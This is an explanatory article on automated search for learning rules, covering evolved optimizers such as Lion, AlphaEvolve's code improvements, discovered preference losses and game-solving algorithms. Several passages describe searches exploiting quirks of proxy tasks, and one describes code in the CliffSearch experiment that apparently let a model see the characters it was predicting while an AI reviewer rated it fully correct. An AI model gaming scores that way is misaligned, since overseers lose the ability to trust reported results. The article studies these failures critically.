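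Many mutations have no effect on what a program does. A new instruction may write to a part of memory that nothing reads, for instance. To avoid scoring the same algorithm twice, the search runs each program on ten training and ten validation examples and turns the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If a recent program had the same fingerprint, the search reuses its score, which makes the search four times faster. Stopping weak programs partway through training makes it another five times faster. The tasks are also tiny. In each one, the program must distinguish two categories from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after a random matrix has compressed every image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. As a result, one ordinary processor core gets through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second.

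### How rare are programs that learn?

Real and colleagues measured how rare good programs are by generating programs at random. For the easiest problem, fitting a linear function, about one program in ten million did better than a hand-designed linear model trained by gradient descent, even after the researchers had simplified the search by supplying only the necessary operations and fixing each function at the right length. On slightly harder problems, good programs were as rare as one in 10¹².

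Real and colleagues found that evolution was five times as efficient as random generation on the easiest problem and could be tens of thousands of times faster on difficult ones. Evolution has an advantage because a half-built algorithm can score better than an empty one, so the search can keep a program that makes crude predictions and improve it, while random generation has to produce every part at once.

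The next test used data that a linear model can't fit. The researchers generated labels with small two-layer neural networks and searched for programs that could reproduce them. With a single task, evolution found the right prediction formula and simply wrote the correct weights into the program as constants. With 100 tasks, each needing different weights, that shortcut no longer worked, and evolution produced code that learned the weights:

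error = label − prediction

d = learning rate × error × (1 for each active hidden unit, 0 for each inactive one)

first-layer weights ← first-layer weights + (d × second-layer weights) × input

second-layer weights ← second-layer weights + d

This is backpropagation with one flaw. The first-layer update follows the chain rule exactly. In the second layer, the change to a weight should also depend on the output of its hidden unit, but the evolved code treats every active unit's output as 1. If a unit's output is 2, the error is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, backpropagation adds 0.1 to the weight, while the evolved code adds 0.05. The change still has the right sign because these units never have negative outputs, and that was evidently enough. In this experiment the researchers again fixed the program's length and supplied only operations that appear in such a network, so the discovery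 was less open-ended than it may sound.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments removed these restrictions. Programs started empty, could grow, and could use nearly all the operations in Predict and Learn. Each search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, and Real and colleagues estimate that a single experiment evaluated a trillion algorithms. The first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. A faulty version of SGD appeared later, and further mutations soon repaired it.

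In 13 of 20 experiments, the best program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of categories that the search had not used. The researchers retuned the constants of the best program overall for full-size images and compared it with two standard methods. For fairness, they gave each standard method as much computation for tuning as the evolved program had needed for search and tuning combined.

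| Two-category tasks from | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The improvement carried over to the three datasets that the search had never used. But the methods it was compared against were weak by the standards of 2020, because the best image classifiers of the time relied on convolution, which the program space could not express.

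The winning program added noise to the input, multiplied two versions of the input together through a weight matrix, scaled each gradient to a standard length, and made its final predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training. Real and colleagues removed each technique in turn and retuned the constants. Accuracy fell by 4.11 percentage points without the summed weights, 1.46 without the multiplication, 1.20 without the scaling and 0.16 without the noise.

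The program switches to the summed weights in a way few programmers would choose. Predict ends by overwriting the current weights with the sum, and Learn starts by restoring the current weights. The two functions alternate during training, so the overwriting makes no difference. During the final test only Predict runs, so the sum stays in place.

Different tasks led the search to evolve different techniques. In searches that started from the two-layer network and allowed only ten passes over the data, all 30 runs developed a learning rate that falls during training, compared with 3 of 30 when programs had 100 passes. One program replaced the learning rate at each step with its arctangent, so it fell smoothly from 0.37 to 0.354, then 0.341, and so on. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs began adding noise inside the network, a known way to prevent overfitting, while none did with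 800. When the task had ten categories instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights, though the researchers do not know why that helps.

People had already invented all four techniques in the winning program, or similar ones. Real and colleagues acknowledged that they had yet to evolve a fundamentally new algorithm.

### Why blind mutation stalls

Each mutation is a guess, and running the mutated program gives only a single score, whereas a meta-gradient gives a slope for every number in a rule. A bad score lets the search discard the edit but doesn't show which edit would have been better. Some improvements also need several changes that are useless until all of them are in place, so selection can't favor the earlier ones.

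Every score also requires a training run. AutoML-Zero kept the average time per score below a millisecond by using toy tasks, but an optimizer for large models has to be tested on more realistic tasks, where each run takes minutes. Goldie and colleagues point out that mutated programs are also hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor because they perform different operations, whereas the candidates in an evolution strategy all perform the same operations with different numbers. In reinforcement learning, each score may also need a compute-intensive simulation. For these reasons, they left direct symbolic evolution out of their experiments.

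Meanwhile the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Chen and colleagues give a rough formula for it. If there are f functions and v variables, and each line uses a arguments on average, the number of programs with l lines is

f^l × v^(a × l)

If each line of a program applies one of 45 functions to two arguments chosen from nine variables, each extra line multiplies the number of possible programs by 45 × 9², or 3,645. A nine-line program, long enough for a simplified AdamW, is one of about 10³² possibilities, even before counting different values for the constants.

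More computing power helps, but not very efficiently. Real and colleagues tested a simplified version of AutoML-Zero with the fingerprints, a second dataset, early stopping and an exchange of programs between cores. This search beat the two-layer network in none of its runs on 10 cores, 10% on 100 cores and 53% on 1,000 cores. Without those additions, it failed in all 30 runs on 1,000 cores.

### What the Lion search changed

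Chen and colleagues kept the cycle of tournament, mutation and removal of the oldest program, but asked much less of it.

| | AutoML-Zero | Lion search |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | The model, its predictions and its learning rule | The optimizer only |
| The gradient | Evolution must find a way to compute it | An input to the program |
| Starting population | Empty programs | 1,000 copies of AdamW |
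| Time to score a program | Under a millisecond on average, on one processor core | Up to about 20 minutes on one TPU chip |
| Programs in one search | About a trillion | 200,000–300,000, of which 20,000–30,000 needed a training run |

The warm start from AdamW matters most. AdamW already contains running averages, a division that adapts the step to each weight, and weight decay, all of which took people many years to develop. The search would have had little hope without it, since the best of more than two million random programs, scored on a task that needed little compute, was still significantly worse than AdamW. The researchers also included a function for blending two values in fixed proportions, so a running average takes one line. They gave each program only two stored variables, so that no result could need more memory than AdamW.

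A search that starts from AdamW may never get far from it, and results varied a good deal between searches. The researchers therefore ran five searches from AdamW, and when progress levelled off after about 300,000 programs, they started another round from the best program so far. On the small tasks used for scoring, this evolution clearly beat both random search and a search that could change only AdamW's constants, even though each had four times as much computation. The improvement there thus came from new formulas as well as better settings.

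The search also reduced computation by checking each program before running it. It traced how every output depends on the inputs, without doing the arithmetic. It could then reject programs that combined values of incompatible types or shapes, recognise differently written programs that computed the same thing, and find lines that had no effect on the output. Late in a search, about 89% of new programs duplicated an earlier one, so reusing old scores cut the computation roughly tenfold. These checks rely on people's knowledge of how programs work, but not on any theory of learning.

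About 70% of the lines in late programs had no effect. The search skipped these lines when it ran a program but left them in the text, where later mutations could connect them to the output. Edits that were useless on their own could build up into a larger change, which eases one difficulty of blind mutation.

Each search used 100 TPU chips for about 72 hours. Scoring a program took one 20-minute training run, so a search had time for about 21,600 runs, which is consistent with the number of programs evaluated. The whole project used about 3,000 TPU-days. VeLO's outer loop used about 40 times as much compute, if the chips are comparable.

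### Programs that suit only the proxy

The scoring tasks were small even by academic standards. One was to train a three-layer image classifier on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Another was to train a two-layer language model on sequences of 32 tokens. Any search that scores thousands of programs on such small tasks will find some that exploit quirks of the tasks.

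Chen and colleagues tracked this during the search by testing the best programs on a task about 500 times larger. At some point in a run, the score on the small task kept rising while the score on the large one began to fall, which they call meta-overfitting. It began about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another. Of 50 searches, half overfitted early, and those that overfitted later tended to yield programs that worked better on the larger task.

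To select programs that would also work on larger tasks, "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms", the paper that introduced Lion, used a funnel. Programs that did well on the proxy moved on to a task ten times larger, and those that beat the baseline there moved on to one a hundred times larger. This eliminated most candidates before the tests required much compute. The funnel adds people's judgement about what the optimizer is for, which the proxy score leaves out, but it doesn't help mutation find better programs.

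A similar problem had occurred in AutoML-Zero. Some of its programs used the length of a certain vector as the learning rate, and that length happened to be about right for the compressed images. On full-size images the vector was longer, and accuracy could fall dramatically. Tuning the constants did not help, because the learning rate was not a constant. Real and colleagues had to read the code to find the line that set the learning rate, then replace the calculation with a number they could tune.

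### From 21 lines to six

The selected program had 21 lines. Software removed nine that had no effect on the output, and Chen and colleagues simplified the remaining 12 by hand. They removed an arcsine and a step that limited the size of the gradient, because the optimizer worked just as well without them. They also removed a hyperbolic cosine, because the next step overwrote its result. Three other lines squared a value m, took the square root and divided m by the result. Dividing a number by its absolute value leaves only its sign, so they replaced all three lines with one sign function.

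The program also stored two running values, but one turned out to be enough. With g for the gradient, the relevant lines were

m ← 0.9 v + 0.1 g

v ← 1.109 m − 0.109 g

Substituting the first into the second gives a single running average of the gradient. If 1.109 is rounded to 1.1, the average keeps 0.99 of its old value at each step, which is Lion's published setting. The unrounded constant gives about 0.998, which makes the average's memory more than five times as long. The published value therefore also depends partly on human rounding.

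The result is Lion, whose name comes from "evolved sign momentum". In the published version, m is the one stored average:

c = 0.9 m + 0.1 g

w ← w − learning rate × (sign(c) + λ w)

m ← 0.99 m + 0.01 g

The sign is +1 or −1, and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Apart from that decay, every weight moves by the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small.

### One step of Lion beside one step of Adam

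The earlier one-weight model starts at w = 1 with a gradient of −4. Lion's average starts at zero, so c = 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, and its sign is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, the weight rises from 1 to 1.1, as it did with Adam, and the stored average becomes −0.04.

The two optimizers give different results if the second batch has a gradient of +4. Adam lowers the weight only to about 1.095. For Lion, c = 0.9 × (−0.04) + 0.1 × 4 = 0.364, which is positive, so the weight goes all the way back to 1.

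After a longer run of gradients in one direction, Lion is harder to reverse than Adam. Suppose 100 batches in a row give a gradient of −4 and the next gives +4. Lion's average is then about −2.5 and c is about −1.9, so Lion moves the weight up by another full step. Adam also moves the weight up, but its step is a fifth shorter than before.

| Gradients so far | Adam's change to the weight | Lion's change to the weight |
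|---|---|---|
| −4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| −4, then +4 | −0.005 | −0.1 |
| −4 a hundred times, then +4 | +0.08 | +0.1 |

Adam takes shorter steps when gradients are inconsistent, but Lion doesn't, so it needs a lower learning rate, typically a third to a tenth of AdamW's. The effective strength of weight decay is the learning rate multiplied by the decay coefficient λ, so λ has to rise to compensate. For one image classifier, Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 1 with AdamW, and a learning rate of 0.0001 and a λ of 10 with Lion.

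Lion stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. In one case this let the researchers train a model on 8 chips instead of 16. Lion's simpler arithmetic also made each training step 2–15% faster.

SignSGD, an earlier hand-designed optimizer, also uses signs and has a version with momentum. Lion differs in using two constants, 0.9 to mix the latest gradient into the current step and 0.99 to update the stored average. The latest gradient thus gets a tenth of the weight in the current step, but its influence on the stored average fades slowly. When the researchers used a single constant for both, an ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 79.46% to about 78.2%, below the 78.89% it reached with AdamW.

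### Lion's original results

Chen and colleagues compared Lion with AdamW, or with Adafactor where memory was limited, and tuned each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay for each task.

| Task | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| Same model, with strong data augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ImageNet, older convolutional network (ResNet-50) | 76.34% | 76.45% |
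| ImageNet without task-specific training (BASIC-L) | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Image generation, distance from real images (lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 7.5-billion-parameter language model, average of 21 language-understanding tasks | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The BASIC-L result was 2 percentage points above the previous record. In image generation, AdamW needed 2.3 times as many steps as Lion to reach its final quality. On JFT, Google's internal image collection, Lion matched AdamW's accuracy on one test with a fifth of the computation. Google also used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on search ads.

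The evidence for language models was weaker. On two modest text collections, Lion reached the same loss as AdamW up to twice as fast. On a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, the researchers saw no difference between Lion and AdamW in how well the models predicted text. The small gains in the table came from tests of the finished models, but Chen and colleagues consider text prediction the more reliable measure.

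The researchers also found that Lion had little or no advantage when the dataset was very large and of high quality, when strong augmentation (random alterations to the training images) made the data more varied, or when the model was a convolutional network. Lion also worked best with large batches. On one classifier its best batch size was 4,096 images, compared with 256 for AdamW, and the researchers expect no advantage below 64. A noisy gradient can easily have the wrong sign, and Lion takes a full step anyway, so averaging over more examples should help it more than it helps AdamW.

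Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the functions they chose for the search favoured optimizers similar to existing ones and left out operations needed for more advanced methods that use curvature. Allowing loops and conditional statements brought no improvement in early trials. The search also took a lot of computation, and people had to simplify the result.

### Searches in narrower spaces

Lion's search was itself a compromise between freedom and cost, and other researchers restricted their searches further. In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bello, Zoph and colleagues used no mutation at all. They trained a controller to propose update formulas assembled from a fixed list of ingredients, such as the gradient g, its running average m and their signs. Two of its formulas were

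PowerSign: e^(sign(g) × sign(m)) × g

AddSign: (1 + sign(g) × sign(m)) × g

PowerSign multiplies the step by about 2.7 if the gradient has the same sign as its running average, and divides it by the same amount if the signs differ. AddSign doubles the step in the first case and cancels it in the second. The controller learned from earlier scores, so its proposals were better than blind guesses, but it could only combine the ingredients it had. Chen and colleagues note that it could not change how the running average was computed, which is an essential part of Lion. In their ImageNet tests, both formulas scored more than a percentage point below AdamW.

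The same approach can be applied to reinforcement learning. For *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), researchers evolved the loss function of DQN, an algorithm that trains an agent to predict the total future reward Q of each action. Its loss is δ², where δ is the difference between Q and a target value. One search started from DQN and used just three simple environments, a lunar-landing game and two small grid worlds. It produced DQNClipped, which switches to pushing Q down whenever Q is far too high. Another produced DQNReg, with the loss

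δ² + k × Q

where k is a constant. The extra term always favours lower predictions. If the target is 5 and k is 0.1, for example, the loss is smallest at Q = 4.95. DQN tends to overestimate rewards, so a correction in this direction makes sense, and people had recently designed related algorithms such as conservative Q-learning. The formula is short enough to read at a glance, and the researchers went on to test it on Atari games.

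By December 2025, a search of this kind could run on one modest graphics processor. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, described each optimizer by a "genome" that lists one to four terms from a menu of seven, their coefficients, and settings such as the learning-rate schedule. The menu included the gradient, its sign, its running average and Adam's update. Starting from a population of 50 that included SGD, Adam, AdamW and RMSProp (a forerunner of Adam), the search ran for 50 generations and took 13 hours. Its winner was

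w ← w − learning rate × (0.73 sign(g) + 3.63 × Adam's update)

On three small image tasks, this rule scored 0.895 on average, compared with 0.872 for Adam, on a scale close to test accuracy. Most of the difference came from CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.697 and Adam scored 0.647. Marfinetz takes the sign term as independent support for Lion's design, but the support is weak because people had already included the sign among the search's available operations, after Lion was known.

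The winning genome also changed the learning-rate schedule to include a warm-up and a gradual decay, and the factor of 3.63 makes the Adam part of each step more than four times as large as it would be at Adam's usual learning rate. Marfinetz did not test how much of the gain came from these settings and how much from the new formula. The rule's running averages also forget old gradients much faster than Adam's, which may simply suit the 500-step training runs used to score candidates. Marfinetz also lists as limits the small networks, the single evolutionary run and the lack of a comparison with Lion.

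## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

A language model has learned from a great deal of code and research, so it can propose edits that suit the program, whereas random mutation edits blindly. It can also change several lines at once, which helps when an improvement works only if all the changes are made together. The rest of the cycle resembles the Lion search.

Google DeepMind first showed in 2023, with a system called FunSearch, that such a search could make new mathematical discoveries. AlphaEvolve is its successor. In the white paper on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind compares the two:

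| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it edits | One Python function of 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerators at once |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a larger language model | No benefit | Better results |
| Scores it can improve | One | Several |

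With fewer candidates, each test can use more compute. Google DeepMind considers about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, whereas a scoring run in the Lion search took 20 minutes on one chip.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A person starts the search by supplying a working program and a function that scores it. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and everything outside them stays fixed. The first version can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same number. The system then repeats five steps:

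1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add equations, advice or whole research papers.
3. A language model replies with a diff, which lists passages of code to find and the text that should replace them.
4. The system applies the diff and tests the new program.
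5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

The white paper illustrates the third step with a small image classifier. In a single reply, the model writes that the network is too shallow and prone to overfitting, adds layers, and changes the optimizer call from Adam to AdamW. The Lion search needed AdamW as its starting point, but a language model can insert AdamW in one edit without being given it.

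Two models propose edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and proposes most of them, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes occasional, higher-quality ones. The system can also use a model to write better instructions for the prompts, and it evolves these instructions in a separate database.

A new program first runs on small, easy cases and moves on to harder ones only if it does well. A similar funnel selected Lion, but here the filter operates throughout the search. A separate model can grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. Tracking several scores often helps even when only one matters. Google DeepMind suggests this is because programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied material.

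The database has to balance improving the best program against exploring others. It uses ideas from two older methods. One divides the programs into "islands" that evolve largely separately, and the other keeps the best program of each kind, not just the best overall.

Google DeepMind tested the parts of this design on two mathematical problems. One was to find ways of multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications, and the other was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. For the first, AlphaEvolve started with a simple program that searches for these methods by gradient descent. In 15 mutations, it replaced Adam with AdamW, added noise to the gradients and rewrote the loss. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known method had needed 49 since 1969. AlphaEvolve thus redesigned a training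 recipe, but only for a single numerical problem.

On both problems, results were clearly worse when every prompt contained the original program instead of later ones, or when prompts left out background information. On the matrix problem, they were also worse when the search used only a small language model, used no evolved instructions, or could edit only the loss function. Each curve averages three runs.

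### Faster code for the same training algorithm

AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to AI training speeds up the multiplication of large matrices on a chip. The matrices don't fit into the chip's fastest memory, so software cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved a short procedure for choosing it. Google DeepMind collected matrix shapes from real use, searched with half of them and tested on the other half. The evolved procedure made the multiplication 23% faster on average than the one the company's engineers had written. This shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which implies that the operation takes up roughly a twentieth of training time. The search took days instead of the months that engineers had previously needed.

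AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the central operation of a transformer, by editing low-level code that a compiler had already optimized. The attention code ran 32% faster, and the steps that prepare its inputs and outputs ran 15% faster. These gains apply to running a trained model on graphics processors, not to training one.

These results are new implementations rather than new learning rules, which makes such searches easier to trust. Engineers can time the new code on the real hardware, which measures exactly what they care about, and compare its output with the old code's. Human experts also confirmed that the attention code was correct for every possible input. A new learning rule has no reference output to match, and its score usually comes from a proxy task.

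Google's reports from 2026 mostly describe more work of this kind. In May, Google DeepMind wrote that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing its next TPUs and had proposed a counterintuitive circuit that went straight into the chip. It also took two days instead of months to find better rules for what a memory cache should discard. In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that Google had opened the system to all its cloud customers.

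The most relevant customer is Klarna, a payments company, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. The search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Klarna's engineers credit "deep architectural rewrites", which suggests changes to the model or its code rather than a new update rule. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius don't say how well optimized the original was, so it's hard to tell how much a carefully tuned system would speed up.

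### DiscoPOP, a loss for preference training

Searches of the same general kind have also produced learning rules. An early example is a loss for preference training, the stage at which a language model learns from pairs of answers of which people preferred one. A loss determines the gradients, so a new one changes what the model learns even if the optimizer stays the same. A standard method called direct preference optimization (DPO) uses

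loss = log(1 + e^(−x))

where x measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. It starts at 0, and the loss falls as it grows. A constant β sets the scale of x.

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the code and scores of several known losses, including DPO, and asked for a new one. Software checked each proposal, returned any error message to GPT-4, and then used the loss to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, went into the next prompt. GPT-4 worked from the record of earlier attempts, without a database or islands.

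In a trial run on image classification, GPT-4 first proposed a known variant of the standard loss and tuned it. It then switched to a different idea based on squared errors, and finally combined the two, which gave another large improvement.

The preference search tried about 100 losses. The one that Lu and colleagues named DiscoPOP blends the DPO loss with an exponential:

loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + s × e^(−x)

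The weight s rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x goes from negative to positive, and most of the change happens between −0.1 and 0.1. This gives the loss an odd shape:

| x | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.787 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.874 |
| 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.740 |

DPO's loss falls throughout, but DiscoPOP's has a hump just above 0, so at the start of training the easiest way to lower the loss is to move slightly toward the *rejected* answer. A person would be unlikely to design this. Lu and colleagues suggest that the hump may help by adding randomness or by changing the emphasis as training goes on.

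DiscoPOP scored 7.92 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.89 for DPO. Five other discovered losses scored higher, but the researchers preferred DiscoPOP because it did consistently well on tasks outside the search. On AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also grades, the model trained with DiscoPOP beat GPT-4's own answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. Corrected for answer length, the figures were 14.8% and 12.8%. However, a published model trained with DPO on the same recipe scored 14.7%, so DiscoPOP's advantage is about as large as the difference between two DPO models. DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO at summarizing forum posts.

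The search used only one value of β, 0.05, and the new loss can fail at others. Training collapsed when β was 2.5 or higher. At 0.01, a model that was supposed to write positive film reviews got stuck writing mostly negative ones. Judging by the formula, this is probably because lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the hump five times as wide in terms of the model's actual probabilities, so the model has much farther to go before the loss starts to fall.

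### Learning rules for games

A second group of discoveries concerns games with hidden information, such as poker. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) learns a strategy for these games by playing against itself repeatedly. In each situation, it keeps a running total of regret for every action, which is how much better the player would have done by taking that action. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If the regrets for folding, calling and raising are −2, 3 and 1, the player calls 75% of the time and raises 25% of the time. The average of all the strategies it has used gradually becomes hard to exploit. CFR stores its strategy in a table rather than in network weights, but it is still a rule for improving play from experience.

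In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had AlphaEvolve rewrite three parts of this procedure: how regrets accumulate, how they determine the next strategy, and how strategies enter the average. The search started from CFR+, a well-known improvement on the original. It scored each candidate by exploitability, the amount that players could gain by switching to their best responses, after 1,000 rounds on four small games. The researchers then compared the winner, VAD-CFR, with seven human-designed versions on 18 games, including the four from the search. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 and was among the top three on the rest.

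The researchers removed the evolved program's mechanisms one at a time. One mechanism, which gave the algorithm its name, tracked how volatile the regrets were. Removing it typically raised exploitability sevenfold on the four games used in the search, but only by about 7% on the other 14. The mechanism had mostly adapted to the search games, which is the meta-overfitting that Chen and colleagues had seen in the Lion search.

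Three mechanisms mattered everywhere. The program leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, so early mistakes don't affect it. It quickly discounts negative regrets, which gives actions that once did badly another chance. It also predicts the next round's regrets and raises them to the power of 1.5, which favours the best action more strongly. If we ignore the prediction, the player in the example above would now call 84% of the time.

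The researchers built a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR, from these three parts. It was about six times more exploitable than VAD-CFR on the search games but about 24% less exploitable on the others. They conclude that the language model is most useful for proposing combinations, which people then test and simplify. Their evidence comes from one run of the search, and all 18 games are small enough to analyse exactly. The 500-round delay is half of the 1,000 rounds used for scoring, so it may need to change for longer runs.

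In a parallel search, AlphaEvolve improved PSRO, a method that builds up a collection of strategies by repeatedly adding the best response to a mixture of the existing ones. AlphaEvolve started from an equal mixture and evolved the rule for choosing the mixture. Compared with standard rules, the evolved rule gave the lowest exploitability on 12 of the 18 games.

Two later papers extend these searches. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms that plan ahead in many different games. A single evolved program proved inadequate, because such an algorithm needs both a general search procedure and specific knowledge of each game. The researchers therefore evolved the two separately and used the changing game knowledge to test whether a search procedure worked in general. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement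 Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over complete update rules for reinforcement learning. The evolved rules were competitive with existing algorithms without a prescribed value function or bootstrapping scheme.

### New optimizers from OPTScientist and CliffSearch

The searches closest to Lion's look for optimizers for language models. In OPTScientist, Li and colleagues gave language-model agents four roles. A theorist suggests a mechanism, a designer writes several programs that use it, an engineer compiles and tests them, and a reviewer scores the results and decides what to try next. The programs are written in a small language whose building blocks include the main parts of AdamW, Lion and Muon, so the search starts from what people already know. Before training, a compiler rejects programs that combine incompatible parts. If the search keeps failing, the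 reviewer can add a new building block to the language.

The winning optimizer, RS-MR, is a modified Muon. Muon adjusts the running average of the gradient for each weight matrix so that no direction dominates the step. RS-MR first scales every row of that average to the same length. After Muon's adjustment, it shrinks the parts of the step that conflict with the latest gradient, and the parts where the running average and the gradient have often conflicted.

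Candidates had to perform well on progressively larger models, from 50 million to 514 million parameters. The final test used a 1.1-billion-parameter model and measured how well it predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. RS-MR scored 0.7984, Muon 0.8029 and AdamW 0.8984. RS-MR improved on Muon by about 0.6% and used 0.4% more optimizer memory.

AdamW scored so far behind that its settings may not have suited the task, so Muon is the more informative baseline. Ten discovered optimizers beat Muon, and the best five differed by less than 0.0001, so RS-MR's lead over the other four means little. Li and colleagues don't report how many programs the search tried. In their appendix, they also credit the ten optimizers to OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, so it isn't clear how much the four specialised roles contributed.

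IBM's *CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) ran a much smaller search. It started from Muon, Adam and AdamW and kept a population of eight programs for three generations, for a total of 32 entries per run, some of them copies. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the edits and also reviewed every program for correctness and originality. Only programs that passed both reviews and scored above the median could be combined. The model could still edit the others individually, to repair them or make them more original. The model's fees came to less than about $10 per run, and most of the time went into training.

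The test was to train a small transformer on the works of Shakespeare. The best new optimizer combined Muon with checks on how reliable the gradient was. It reached a loss of 1.77, compared with 2.44 for Adam. The best optimizer from a second run reached 1.78. Two further runs, with more prescriptive prompts, produced no approved optimizer that beat Adam.

Mroueh and colleagues used the same settings for every optimizer instead of tuning each one, so part of the gain may come from settings that didn't suit Adam. The training text is also short enough for a model to memorise. In a related experiment with the same data, the researchers saw models fit the training text closely but predict new text poorly. An optimizer could do well on such a test by slowing memorisation, which would be less useful for a large model that sees most of its text only once.

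That related experiment, which evolved part of the model's architecture, raises doubts about using a language model as reviewer. Its winner reached a loss of 0.0073 on text that the model hadn't trained on. A loss that low would require giving the correct next character a probability of about 99%, which no model can do for unfamiliar prose. The new code most likely gave the model access to the characters it was supposed to predict. Mroueh and colleagues present the result as a breakthrough, and the reviewing model gave it full marks for correctness. The reviewer did catch an error elsewhere, rejecting a high-scoring optimizer for a faulty correction to its running average. But a language model can write much more elaborate code than random mutation can, and that code may raise the score in ways that are hard to spot.

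### Why some models search better than others

The choice of language model affects these searches, but only partly because some models are better at the task. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 models on eight tasks. The tasks included planning short routes, improving prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into bins. For each task, every model started from the same initial solutions and produced ten new ones in each of 30 generations. They ran each search twice, which produced 72,000 candidates in total.

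Models that solved a task well without any search usually got better results with search, too. But models with nearly equal starting ability often got very different final results. When searching for a route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B performed similarly at the start. Gemini then kept making small improvements among increasingly similar routes, while Mistral kept producing very different routes and failed to build on the good ones.

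This contrast held more generally. The frequency with which a run beat its own best result explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as starting ability did. Novelty, measured as a candidate's distance from everything tried before, explained almost none of it. Novelty made an improvement more likely only while the search stayed close to solutions that already worked. Large edits were associated with worse results, mainly because they were less likely to improve on the parent.

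Some of this is true almost by definition, since a run that improves often will tend to finish with a high score. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they paired models of similar starting ability and let the one that was worse at refining write some of the edits. As that model's share of the edits grew, results fell steadily on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompts. This supports the explanation, although swapping models changes more than refinement skill.

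The learning rules in this section look like refinements of existing methods. DiscoPOP blends two known losses, RS-MR adds row scaling and selective shrinking to Muon, and VAD-CFR pushes ideas from earlier versions of CFR to extremes. A language model's edits are more likely to work partly because they stay close to published work.

However, the study's findings may not fully apply to such searches. None of its tasks involved a learning rule, and its models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are several generations old. Each run also had only 300 candidates. AlphaEvolve deliberately keeps different kinds of program, which may help only over the thousands of candidates it typically tries.

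## How much can coding agents improve an optimizer on their own?

In AlphaEvolve, ordinary software runs the search and the language model only supplies edits. A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, read files and keep notes, so it can run the whole search itself. It reads the training logs, forms a hypothesis about what limits the result, rewrites any part of the training script, launches the run and chooses the next experiment.

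Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes an agent, running the model Kimi K3, that tried SOAP, an existing optimizer that rescales gradients along directions estimated from earlier ones. The loss was 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon. An evolutionary search would have recorded the bad score and moved on. The agent instead built a tiny quadratic problem on which SOAP also did badly, and found that SOAP's updates were almost perpendicular to the gradient, so they barely lowered the loss. SOAP changes its directions from time to time, and the agent's code had converted the running average of squared gradients to the new directions with a formula that is valid only for unsquared ones. Rebuilding the average fixed the bug and lowered the loss to 3.57, but that was still worse than Muon, so the agent gave up on SOAP.

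### Autoresearch

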